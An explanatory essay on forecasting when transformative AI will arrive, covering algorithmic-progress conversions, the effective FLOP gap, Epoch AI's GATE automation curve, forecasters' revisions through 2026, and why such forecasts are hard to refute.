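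A rough check is to multiply the compute savings from the main improvements that developers adopted after 2020. Balancing model size and data better saves 3.7x at 1e22 FLOP, according to Gundlach and colleagues, and perhaps 10x at the frontier, according to Forethought. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, save 2x according to Gundlach and colleagues and up to 20x in another study that Forethought cites. Better data saved 12x in Patel and Han's small runs, but Forethought cites evidence that filtering data stops helping at large scale, so the low estimate is 1x, meaning no saving. Other changes to the Transformer save about 1.3x.

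| Improvement | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance of model size and data | 3.7x | 10x |
| Mixture of experts | 2x | 20x |
| Better data | 1x | 12x |
| Other changes to the Transformer | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| Product | about 10x | about 3,100x |
| Equivalent annual rate over five years | 1.6x | 5x |

The tenfold saving from reasoning training would raise these rates to 2.5x and 7.9x a year. But gains measured separately overlap, so Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of only 7.9x, while multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7x. A rate of 3x a year since 2020 is therefore plausible, although the evidence is too weak to exclude 2x or 5x.

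Even with the correct rate of algorithmic progress, the conversion could count some progress twice, because Cotra's requirement already gives researchers in 2020 years to experiment with far more compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances in the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. With that compute, the 2020 researchers would probably have discovered the better balance of model size and data, and Cotra mentions a mixture-of-experts model that already existed. To that extent, "2020 algorithms" already includes some later improvements, and multiplying the compute of recent runs by the full algorithmic gain since 2020 exaggerates what those runs have tested.

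### Do the gains carry over to transformative tasks?

The conversion is weakest where it applies efficiency gains measured on one task to another. It should use the gain in training a transformative model, but researchers can only measure gains on tasks that models can already do. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model to answer exam questions but doesn't help train one to run a company, converting a run using the exam gain makes it look twice as large as it should.

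Measured gains vary with the task. Mertens and colleagues found 7.5x on MMLU-Pro but 11x on a test of difficult mathematics over the same period. More surprisingly, Patel and Han found that The Pile, a dataset that added scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions to web text, did much worse than an older collection of web pages. Their test consisted mostly of easy multiple-choice questions in the style of web prose, so most of the added material may have helped little. The Pile might well have done better than the older collection on a coding test.

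Developers also choose data and training tasks to suit the tests they care about, and Epoch AI thinks this should make readers slightly more sceptical of fast rates. The problem may be larger for reinforcement learning. Redwood Research found much longer time horizons on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, which suggests that recent gains are uneven even within software.

There is some evidence that gains carry over. Ho and colleagues' single capability score predicts time horizons quite well, with an R² of 0.85 on a logarithmic scale, and the estimate based on time horizons is close to those based on loss and exam questions. But METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with clear solutions, and include none of the long, messy work, such as managing people for years, that would make a model transformative.

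A forecaster can put this doubt into the formula with a number s, the share of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, that carries over:

run in base-year terms = physical FLOP × g^(s × t)

If algorithms improve 3x a year and s is one half, the gain over five years is about 16x instead of 243x. The run of 1e26 FLOP then counts as 1.6e27 FLOP, and the cut removes 11% of the broad prior instead of 18%. Nobody has measured s. A forecaster has to use the same value of s for future years, so poor transfer weakens the update and also moves the predicted arrival date later.

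The absence of transformative AI is also some evidence about how fast algorithms improve on transformative tasks. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to rates of 1.3x, 3x and 10x a year. A hard cut then removes 22% of the forecast's probability, averaged across the three rates. Success by 2025 was most likely under the 10x rate, so the weight on that rate falls from 33% to 26%. The failure of past runs is therefore evidence for both a higher compute requirement and slower algorithmic progress.

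The base year is also uncertain. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, reader David Schneider-Joseph points out that Cotra judged how far machines fall short of the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. If so, the number of years in the conversion is partly arbitrary, and at 3x a year, a two-year error changes the result ninefold. The objection is weaker for the data requirements in Cotra's neural network hypotheses, because she fitted those to models of the time.

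### Restating the requirement in current algorithms

A forecaster can instead leave the run in physical FLOP and convert the requirement:

requirement with later algorithms = base-year requirement / g^t

At 3x a year, five years of algorithmic progress lowers every requirement by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The broad prior's mean falls from 32 to 29.6, and a cut at 1e26 physical FLOP removes 18% of the probability, the same as before. A forecaster can convert either the run or the requirement, but converting both would count the progress twice.

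Restating the compute requirement for newer algorithms can put probability back on values that an earlier update ruled out. Cotra noted that this might happen below 1e23 FLOP. Suppose a forecaster cuts off the broad prior at 1e23 FLOP in 2020, then restates the remaining distribution for 2025 algorithms, assuming efficiency improves 3x a year. The lower limit falls to about 4e20 FLOP, and 3.7% of the probability lies below 1e23. This doesn't undo the earlier update, because a 1e23 FLOP run with 2025 methods is a better attempt than the run that failed in 2020.

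The failure of larger runs in 2025 rules out those low values again, provided that the runs used 2025 methods and the gains apply at both scales. But if algorithms improve another 3x by 2026, requirements between 3.3e25 and 1e26 FLOP become possible again. On the broad prior, after a hard cut in 2025, a run of 1e26 FLOP that was not enough that year has about a 4% chance of being enough with 2026 methods.

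## What partial automation says about the full requirement

A forecaster who applies a hard cut considers only whether each training run produced transformative AI, and ignores the fact that the resulting models can already do some paid work. If the share of tasks AI can do rises with effective compute, the share it can do now is evidence about how much compute the rest would take.

### The effective FLOP gap

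Davidson built his forecast around this relationship. He defines the effective FLOP gap as how many times more effective compute is needed for AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks than for AI that could readily perform 20% of them, measured by value. ("Readily" allows firms up to a year to adapt.) He calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

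Davidson's best guess is that the gap is four OOMs, but he thinks anything from about one to eight is plausible. The evidence is weak and conflicting. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five OOMs. The gap would be more than five OOMs if short-horizon training were enough for the first 20% of tasks but the rest needed training with horizons of months.

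Comparisons with brains suggest a smaller gap. In people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolates this to 120 points for a brain ten times larger, which seems to him enough to cross the gap, though he admits the extrapolation is a stretch. A model ten times larger might need 100 times more training compute, so the gap would be two OOMs. Another reason to expect a smaller gap is that firms have to rearrange a job before AI can take over part of it, so AI that can readily do so may be almost good enough to take over the whole job.

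The full requirement also limits the gap between it and the compute needed for 20% of tasks. Davidson's median full requirement is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he thought 1e27 effective FLOP would not be enough for 20% of tasks, so the gap had to be under nine orders of magnitude. If the full requirement were 1e30 FLOP, the same judgement would limit the gap to under three orders of magnitude.

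### A floor or a ceiling

Let C be the effective compute of the largest run, T the full requirement and G the gap, written as a factor. AI reaches the 20% mark at T / G. If models trained with C cannot readily perform 20% of tasks, then C is less than T / G, so

T > C × G

If they can, the inequality turns round and T is at most C × G.

With C at 1e26 FLOP, the absence of transformative AI shows only that T is above 1e26. If models have not reached the 20% mark, T is above 1e27 if the gap is one order of magnitude, and above 1e30 if it is four. If models have passed the mark, T is below those figures instead. The table updates the broad normal prior (mean 32, standard deviation 4) on each case, assuming the prior describes the requirement with algorithms from the year of the run.

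| Gap | Requirement if AI is below 20% | Median afterwards (log10 FLOP) | Requirement if AI has passed 20% | Median afterwards (log10 FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 OOM | above 1e27 | 32.5 | 1e26 to 1e27 | 26.5 |
| 4 OOMs | above 1e30 | 33.6 | 1e26 to 1e30 | 28.5 |
| 8 OOMs | above 1e34 | 36.1 | 1e26 to 1e34 | 30.8 |

The hard cut at 1e26 moved the median only from 32 to 32.3. With a gap of four OOMs, learning whether AI has passed the 20% mark moves the median to 28.5 if it has and 33.6 if it has not. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year (fivefold from physical compute and threefold from algorithms), developers starting from 1e26 reach 28.5 in about two years and 33.6 in about six and a half.

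C has to be in the same units as the requirement. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a run of 1e26 FLOP in 2025 is equivalent to 2.4e28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. With a gap of four OOMs, the bound on a requirement stated in terms of 2020 algorithms is then 2.4e32 FLOP.

Nobody knows how wide the gap is, so a forecaster has to average over possible widths. Suppose that, regardless of the requirement, the gap is one OOM with probability 25%, four with probability 50% and eight with probability 25%. Failure to reach the 20% mark at 1e26 then removes 35% of the broad prior, about five times as much as the hard cut. It also lowers the expected gap from 4.25 OOMs to 3.4, because for any given requirement, a wider gap means that AI should have reached 20% with less compute.

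Davidson made only the second of these updates. He discarded combinations of inputs that implied the AI of 2023 could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. He left the requirement distribution alone because Cotra had already adjusted it for the apparent distance from transformative AI, and he didn't want to count that evidence twice. That was sensible, but AI that cannot do even 1% of the work is stronger evidence of a high requirement than AI that merely falls short of transforming the economy, so he should probably have raised the requirement somewhat.

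### The automation curve in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a full curve for the share of tasks AI can do. The share stays at an initial value, f₀, until effective compute reaches a threshold. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100% at T:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (c − t + d) / d

Here c and t are the base-ten logarithms of C and T, and d is the number of OOMs between the threshold and T. By default, T is 10^36.5 (about 3e36) effective FLOP, f₀ is 10%, and the largest run at the start of 2025 is 5e25. That run is 10.8 OOMs below T, and d defaults to 0.55 of this distance, or 5.9 OOMs. The share of tasks therefore stays at 10% until about 4e30 effective FLOP, after which each OOM adds about 15 percentage points. The share reaches 20% at 1.7e31 and 50% at 1.6e33.

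GATE also lets run-time compute replace some training compute. By default, every two OOMs of extra run-time compute per task replace one OOM of training compute, up to a limit of five extra OOMs at run time. At that limit, a model can do tasks that would otherwise require about 300 times its training compute.

Rearranging the equation gives the requirement implied by an observed share:

t = c + d × (1 − f) / (1 − f₀)

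If AI trained with 1e27 effective FLOP could do 20% of tasks and d is 5.9, the full requirement would be about 2e32 effective FLOP, more than four OOMs below GATE's default. An error of ten percentage points in the share would change this estimate by only two thirds of an OOM, while an error of one OOM in d would change it by nearly one OOM. If the share were still at its initial 10%, the formula would give only a lower bound of about 9e32.

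The economic model GATE can also simulate investors who make the same inference from partial automation. They don't know which automation curve is true, so they start with several candidates, five by default, and revise the probability of each as they observe how much AI automates.

The default requirement seems to mix base years. Epoch AI took it from Cotra, who assumed 2020 algorithms, but *GATE* measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the equivalent requirement would be about 1e34. Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that GATE's outputs are not its own forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general dynamics.

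### Problems with the observed share

No one has measured the share of tasks that AI could readily automate. Davidson put it at under 1% in 2023, because estimates of the size of the AI market were only $10 billion to $100 billion. GATE starts from 10% in 2025, but two years of progress explain little of the difference. Epoch AI based the 10% partly on the share of world output spent on computing by the 2000s and partly on a study of how automation changed work between 1987 and 2017, so it includes a lot of ordinary computing.

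Revenue is easier to observe but understates how much AI can automate. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it pays for labour, so Davidson values the automation of 1% of cognitive tasks at about $0.5 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion would then correspond to 0.13% of cognitive tasks. But AI can be much cheaper than the labour it replaces, as it is for debugging. If AI generally cost a tenth as much as people, $65 billion of revenue could replace $650 billion of labour, or 1.3% of tasks. Revenue also leaves out tasks that firms could hand over to AI within a year but haven't yet. A forecaster who relies on revenue could therefore conclude that AI is still below the 20% mark when it is already above it, and mistake an upper bound on the requirement for a lower bound.

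The hardest tasks may also need far more compute than a straight-line extrapolation implies. Progress on code that a computer can check may be weak evidence about how much compute it takes to automate running a company. If the gap between the 20% mark and full automation is eight OOMs, passing the mark at 1e26 FLOP puts the ceiling on the full requirement at 1e34, and 69% of the broad prior was already below that. Passing the mark is therefore strong evidence of a low requirement only if there are other reasons to rule out a wide gap.

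The shape of the curve can also produce odd results for the easiest tasks, because Davidson's code ties the compute needed for the first few percent of tasks to the size of the gap. Suppose a forecaster raises the full requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 and widens the gap from four OOMs to seven, so that the 20% mark stays at 1e32. The compute needed for 5% of tasks then falls from about 4e30 to 3e29, even though learning that the hardest tasks need more compute is no reason to lower the estimate for the easiest ones.

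A simpler limitation of GATE is that its list of tasks is fixed. If automation creates new kinds of work for people, AI could do every task on the original list without automating the whole economy.

### Why growing ability can outweigh "not yet"

With a gap of four OOMs, models trained with 1e26 FLOP have passed the 20% mark if the full requirement is below 1e30. After the hard cut at 1e26, the broad prior gives this a probability of 26%. Suppose models start finishing software projects that would take a person several days, and a forecaster thinks this is four times as likely if AI has passed the mark as if it hasn't. The odds rise from 0.35 to 1.4, and the probability to 58%. The median requirement falls from about 2e32 after the hard cut to below 1e30.

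The absence of transformative AI has a much smaller effect, because it rules out little of the broad prior and leaves the odds between the remaining values unchanged. Evidence of growing ability changes those odds, so even a modest likelihood ratio can outweigh the earlier update. The factor of four is only an illustration, and someone who expects easily checked software to be automated long before most other work should use a factor closer to one.

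### How forecasters changed their estimates

The best-known forecasts did not move steadily later as larger training runs failed to produce transformative AI. The table gives their medians, which are for different milestones.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI, less demanding definition | about 2040 |
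| 2023 | Kokotajlo | AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| 2023 | Cotra | AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs | 2036 |
| 2023 | Erdil | AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs | 2063 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
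| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 |

In 2020, Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. Two years later she raised this to 35%, which tripled the odds. She did so because she was using a less demanding definition, progress had been surprisingly fast, and she now thought it more likely that short-horizon training would be enough, which shifts weight towards the hypotheses in her distribution that need less compute. She also saw reasons for later dates, including possible regulation and the huge investment needed, but they did not outweigh the reasons for earlier ones.

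*AI Timelines*, a 2023 exchange between Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, shows that the absence of transformative AI does little to settle when it will arrive. Each of them had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question, but their median estimates were still 4, 13 and 40 years away.

In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, a reader judged that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario, but that Kokotajlo's expectations for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive. Erdil had imagined individual labs earning about $30 billion a year after ten years, and Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than twice that within three years. He clearly underestimated the pace of commercial growth, but this is weaker evidence against his date for automating 99% of remote jobs, because revenue can grow a lot before AI can do the hardest of those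 jobs.

Sometimes a disappointing scale-up did move a forecast later. In August 2025, Greenblatt observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that developers had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jump. Over 2025, Greenblatt's median for the full automation of AI research moved from about 2032 to 2034. This is a better way to update than only ruling out compute levels that have already failed to produce transformative AI, because Greenblatt had said roughly how much improvement a successful scale-up might bring and could compare that with what happened. The estimate moved earlier in 2026, after Redwood Research saw what agents could do on very large software projects.

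The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone it calls Automated Coder, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that between January and April, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their median forecasts about a year and a half earlier, mostly because coding agents were improving faster than expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the ability required, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

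*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of estimating the compute needed for Automated Coder, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, though the forecasters chose the inputs to each themselves. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, between the other two forecasters' medians.

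The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. At this milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

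Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of this by November, even with their most aggressive model. The surprise was large, but it came mostly from one report, and the group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. The new evidence is also mainly about how fast effective compute will grow, so a forecaster could accept all of it and expect transformative AI years sooner without changing the requirement distribution.

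Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. A forecaster would have been fairly accurate by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months.

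### The case for keeping long timelines

People who expect a long wait can accept most of this record. Their main argument is that getting a model to do impressive work is much easier than making it reliable enough to take over a job. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that worked on the *AI 2027* timeline, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors thought. It cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said the obstacle for coding agents was "Actually making it work." Models have improved a lot since then, but they still failed Epoch AI's test of ordinary office work in November 2026.

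A forecaster with an early median can still give meaningful probability to a long wait. In August 2026, Lifland's 90th percentile for Automated Coder was October 2070, four decades after his median. According to the AI Futures Project, he had moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of training data. The group's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who expects governments or companies to slow it down should choose later dates, even with the same distribution over the compute requirement.

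A wide effective FLOP gap supports a high requirement, but it doesn't necessarily delay AGI by much. In Davidson's model, AI that can do part of the work speeds up research and attracts investment, so for a given requirement, a wider gap brings full automation sooner. With a requirement of 1e39 FLOP and a gap of six OOMs, his model puts full automation in 2050, while Cotra's method puts it in 2062. He concluded that AGI will probably arrive by 2060 unless the requirement is large and the gap is narrow. But his model does not include data or training environments as separate inputs. If AI can only learn the last tasks from years of real work, faster research may not lead to their automation much sooner.

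## Why these forecasts can hardly be refuted before their target dates

Forecasters can look at the same record and stay decades apart because a year without transformative AI is roughly what most of them expected. It is easy to calculate how little such a year is worth as evidence. Let F(t) be the probability that a forecast gives to arrival by the end of year t. The likelihood of no arrival is 1 − F(t), so if transformative AI has not arrived, the likelihood ratio in favour of the later of two forecasts is

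ratio = (1 − F_later(t)) / (1 − F_earlier(t))

Epoch AI's 2023 model and Cotra's 2020 model are useful to compare because their medians are far apart, at 2029 and about 2050. The probabilities in the table below come from Epoch AI and, for Cotra's own inputs, from *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Summaries of her forecast differ by about a percentage point, which hardly matters here. Her figure for 2028 was about 5%, so her figure for 2025 was lower.

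| No arrival by the end of | Epoch AI's chance of arrival by then | Cotra's chance of arrival by then | Ratio in favour of Cotra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 10% | under 5% | between 1.05 and 1.11 |
| 2030 | 57% | 8% | 2.1 |
| 2050 | 85% | 46% | 3.6 |
| 2100 | 91% | 78% | 2.4 |

Someone who began with even odds between the two models should have assigned a probability of 51% to 53% to Cotra's by the end of 2025. If transformative AI is still absent at the end of 2030, the year after Epoch AI's median, that probability rises only to 68%. If it is still absent in 2100, the probability will have fallen again, because Cotra's model also makes arrival likely by then.

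The absence of transformative AI by date t can count against a forecast by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − F(t)), whichever rival it is compared with, because the numerator of the fraction cannot exceed one. At the forecast's median date, this limit is two to one, even against a rival that was certain transformative AI would not arrive by then. A ratio of ten to one is impossible until the date by which the forecast gave a 90% chance of arrival, which is 2084 in Epoch AI's model.

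Arrival would be much more informative than non-arrival. If transformative AI came by the end of 2030, the ratio would be 57 to 8, or about seven to one, in favour of Epoch AI. Strong evidence against a forecast of late arrival can therefore appear quickly, while evidence against a forecast of early arrival builds up only slowly.

The absence of transformative AI is even weaker evidence than the table suggests, because both models forecast when a sufficient training run becomes affordable. If a visible result comes two years after that, the absence of transformative AI at the end of 2030 tests only the forecasts for 2028, when Epoch AI's figure was still below 50%, and the ratio falls below 1.9. Cotra expected her model to overestimate the chance of arrival in the first few years, since datasets, testing and regulation might not be ready even if the compute was.

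### Why the evidence comes so late

A forecast that spreads its probability widely rules out almost nothing. Suppose two forecasters have median requirements of 1e30 and 1e34 FLOP, and that runs of 1e32 effective FLOP have definitely failed to produce transformative AI. If each distribution is normal on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the failure favours the higher estimate by 43 to 1. If the standard deviation is four orders of magnitude, as in the broad prior used earlier, the ratio is only 2.2 to 1. The estimates behind Cotra's distribution run from 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP, and *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from 2022, notes that a pessimist could say such a range barely constrains expectations.

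Narrow forecasts don't have this protection. Moravec's date of 2010 was plainly wrong by 2011. Yudkowsky made a similar mistake in 1999, when he wrote that 2020 was the most realistic estimate for AI that improves itself past human control of events. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he recalls this with some embarrassment, but prefers it to giving an equally bad median with a dignified, very wide distribution that avoids plain falsification. He is partly right, because a forecaster with a wide distribution learns slowly whether its centre was in the right place, but such a distribution is still the honest choice for someone who really is that uncertain.

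These forecasts are also hard to refute because nobody observes the compute requirement until someone meets it. Failed runs give only a lower limit, and a loose one if the developers might have used the compute badly. Even a successful run would not reveal the quantity in Cotra's distribution, which is the compute required with 2020 algorithms. If a run in 2030 produced transformative AI, a forecaster would have to multiply its compute by ten years of algorithmic progress to estimate the 2020 requirement. Epoch AI puts the rate of progress at 3x a year with an interval of 2x to 6x, which gives a ten-year gain of between about 1,000x and 60 million x. The 2020 requirement would therefore still be uncertain by almost five orders of magnitude, and nobody is going to train an enormous model with obsolete methods to settle it.

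Cotra's distribution also contains no predictions about abilities short of the target. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be evidence for or against a requirement of 1e28 or 1e38 FLOP without an added assumption about what models with less compute can do. Davidson's model and GATE include such an assumption, an automation curve, but its shape is based largely on judgement. If a prediction about partial automation fails, the curve may be wrong rather than the compute requirement.

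Forecasts also depend on how the target is worded. The superforecasters in the tournament gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and transformative AI, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, a 3.75% chance. They also gave growth above 15% a 3% chance by 2100, which is inconsistent with their higher figure for a date thirty years earlier. Differences in wording can change a forecast more than several years without transformative AI would.

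The published forecast can change too. Until January 2024, Epoch AI's charts showed probabilities conditional on transformative AI arriving this century. Under that convention, the current 57% probability by 2030 would appear as about 63%. Epoch AI logged this and its other changes, so a scorer who checks the log, rather than just comparing screenshots, can allow for them.

### Scoring the inputs

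The supply side of these models is much easier to check, because each year brings new evidence on spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, compared Cotra's inputs with its superforecasters' median forecasts. The tournament questions did not match her inputs exactly; the one on algorithms, for example, covered only image classifiers. The last column gives later estimates, most of them from Epoch AI's measured trends.

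| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $61 million in 2023 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.3 years |
| Time for the compute needed to halve through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |

The superforecasters had two more years of data than Cotra and still did worse on hardware. The cost of the largest run passed their 2024 forecast a year early. They also expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra expected it to double every 2.5 years. They forecast algorithmic progress more accurately than she did, though both greatly underestimated it.

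Forecasts of an input can be hard to score. The Forecasting Research Institute judged in 2023 that both forecasts of FLOP per dollar were already inaccurate, and that Cotra's 3.8e18 was bound to end up closer than the superforecasters' 7e17. This implies the true figure was already above both, but Epoch AI's model of the same year used 4e17, which is below both. The figure depends on whether the scorer uses retail prices or the discounts that large companies get, and on how much of a chip's peak speed a training run achieves. Scorers could settle this dispute by agreeing on a method of measurement, but no similar agreement would reveal how much compute transformative AI requires.

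In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten scored the inputs over a longer period, using a 2025 report card for Davidson's model. It found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of compute. They had left out growth in the length of training runs, which Epoch AI measures at 1.4x a year, or more than fivefold over five years. Their large error was on algorithmic progress, which they assumed would be 1.3x a year but was measured at 3x. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7x a year.

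Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6x as the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected. This looks like a slip, because the essay gives the same figure for the measured growth of physical compute alone. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.4x (1.41 for spending, 1.32 for prices and 1.3 for algorithms), and the report card gives about 2.5x for Davidson's original settings. So the forecasters underestimated growth by more than the essay suggests.

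Astral Codex Ten estimates that AGI would need about twelve orders of magnitude more compute than the models of 2020.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Date, starting from 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4x a year (Cotra's later rates) | 31 | 2051 |
| 5.6x a year (the same, with algorithms at 3x) | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7x a year (measured) | 12 | about 2032 |

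This arithmetic is crude, since Cotra expected spending to grow faster than this before 2025 and to slow later. Still, correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes about fifteen of the thirty-one years.

Few people saw in advance that so much depended on this one number. In 2022 *Biological Anchors* tried different weights on the hypotheses, slower economic growth, a lower ceiling on spending, slower chip progress and faster algorithms. Together these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because they pulled in opposite directions. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer, arguing that a model that looks complicated can depend on one or two parameters, but mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Hobbhahn correctly guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster. He also objected that Cotra had used fixed values for the rates, when a probability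 distribution for each would have widened the forecast and shown which rates mattered most.

### Whether correct inputs vindicate the requirement

Astral Codex Ten draws the encouraging conclusion from all this that the framework was sound and one bad parameter spoiled its forecast. When the report card put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model, the result was AGI in 2030, which matches what many informed people now expect.

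But the report card changed the compute requirement as well as the growth rates. Updating the rates alone moved full automation in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034, and lowering the requirement as well moved it to late 2028. The average over a range of scenarios, some with slower growth, was 2030. The report card combined an estimate that models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks with Davidson's assumption that six orders of magnitude separate 1% from 100% automation, which lowered the requirement from 1e36 to about 2e32 FLOP. Because this calculation cuts the original requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, it can't be evidence that the original was right.

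Cotra's model needs less adjustment, which counts in its favour. As the table of growth rates shows, the corrected rates bring its forecast to the early 2030s without any change to the distance. However, because AGI has not arrived, this test compares the forecast only with other forecasts, and it is also lenient. At a growth rate of 10.7x a year, an error of four orders of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by only four years, compared with ten years at Cotra's 2.4x. Many different requirements now give a date around 2030, so such a date is weak evidence for any one of them.

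Moravec's forecast shows that the inputs can be right even when the estimated compute requirement is wrong. According to *Biological Anchors*, computers reached the processing power he had projected for 2010 two years early, and his estimate of the brain's computation was within about two orders of magnitude of Cotra's. He was wrong to think that a computer of that power would be enough. Checking his inputs in 2008 would have shown that they were accurate, but would not have revealed this mistake.

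A 2026 reply to an Astral Codex Ten essay attacked the requirement more directly. The essay had argued that the implausible hypotheses did little harm because the highest and lowest cancelled out. The critic compared this to an economist who forecasts sensible growth for next year, but whose low scenario is the Second Coming and whose high scenario is aliens sharing their technology. A prime minister would wonder how the economist had arrived at the middle of the range, even if it looked fine. The critic added that rough estimates work when each step is off by a modest factor in a random direction. Five steps that are each off by a factor of two usually give a total error of about a factor of five. But if one step measures something irrelevant, such as the computation in the nervous systems of prehistoric worms, averaging it with other numbers does not correct the error.

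This is persuasive against the claim that the requirement distribution has been confirmed, but it doesn't show that the distribution is wrong. Cotra gave the evolution hypothesis only 10% of the weight, and removing it would leave most of the distribution where it was. The critic was less persuasive in treating extra compute at run time as the kind of paradigm shift that Yudkowsky had predicted. Others replied that such compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute.

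A commenter on the essay suggested that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as general opinion, through several changes other than faster algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten replied that she had used the only suitable study available, which left her little freedom on that input. Both could be right, because she still had a great deal of freedom in choosing the hypothesis weights. Nobody can tell from the published numbers whether such an adjustment took place, which is a good reason to score each input separately rather than judging the model by whether its overall result is plausible.

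### No information, or a loose bound

Yudkowsky's objection goes beyond the forecasts' inputs. He argues that the arrival date depends on the hardware available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware they need given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He likens comparing a machine's computation with the brain's to noting that the brain runs on 20 watts and predicting AGI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts. In his view, people recognize that the power comparison is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy, and they would find the computation comparison absurd too if they knew more. *Biological Anchors* illustrates the worry with an imaginary Victorian who observes that the moon travels through space, extrapolates the growth of ships until they are as big as the moon, and predicts spaceships for 2052.

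He also tested the method on the past. If algorithms had doubled in efficiency only every two or three years, researchers with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times more compute should have been able to match any result of 2021. He thought this was plainly false, because networks of more than a few layers barely worked in 2006. The evidence from chess is more mixed. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, calculated that modern chess algorithms would have won the 1995 computer championship with about fifty times less compute than the winner used. But hardly any amount of compute would bring the old algorithms up to the standard of 2015. So a multiplier works well for estimating how much compute new algorithms save in matching an old result, but badly for estimating what old algorithms would need to match a new one. Cotra made the second kind of estimate when she asked how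 much compute transformative AI would require with 2020 algorithms.

Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, concedes much of this in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI the way the model describes, with one giant run of trial and error. He expects narrower systems to spread through the economy and gradually take on more, with data and new designs mattering as well as compute. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter. Karnofsky argues that the model shows that by 2060 developers could afford nearly the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing, and would have had forty years to solve the other problems. It would then be at least mildly surprising if they had not succeeded.

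He turned this into probabilities and also stated which other answers he would find reasonable.

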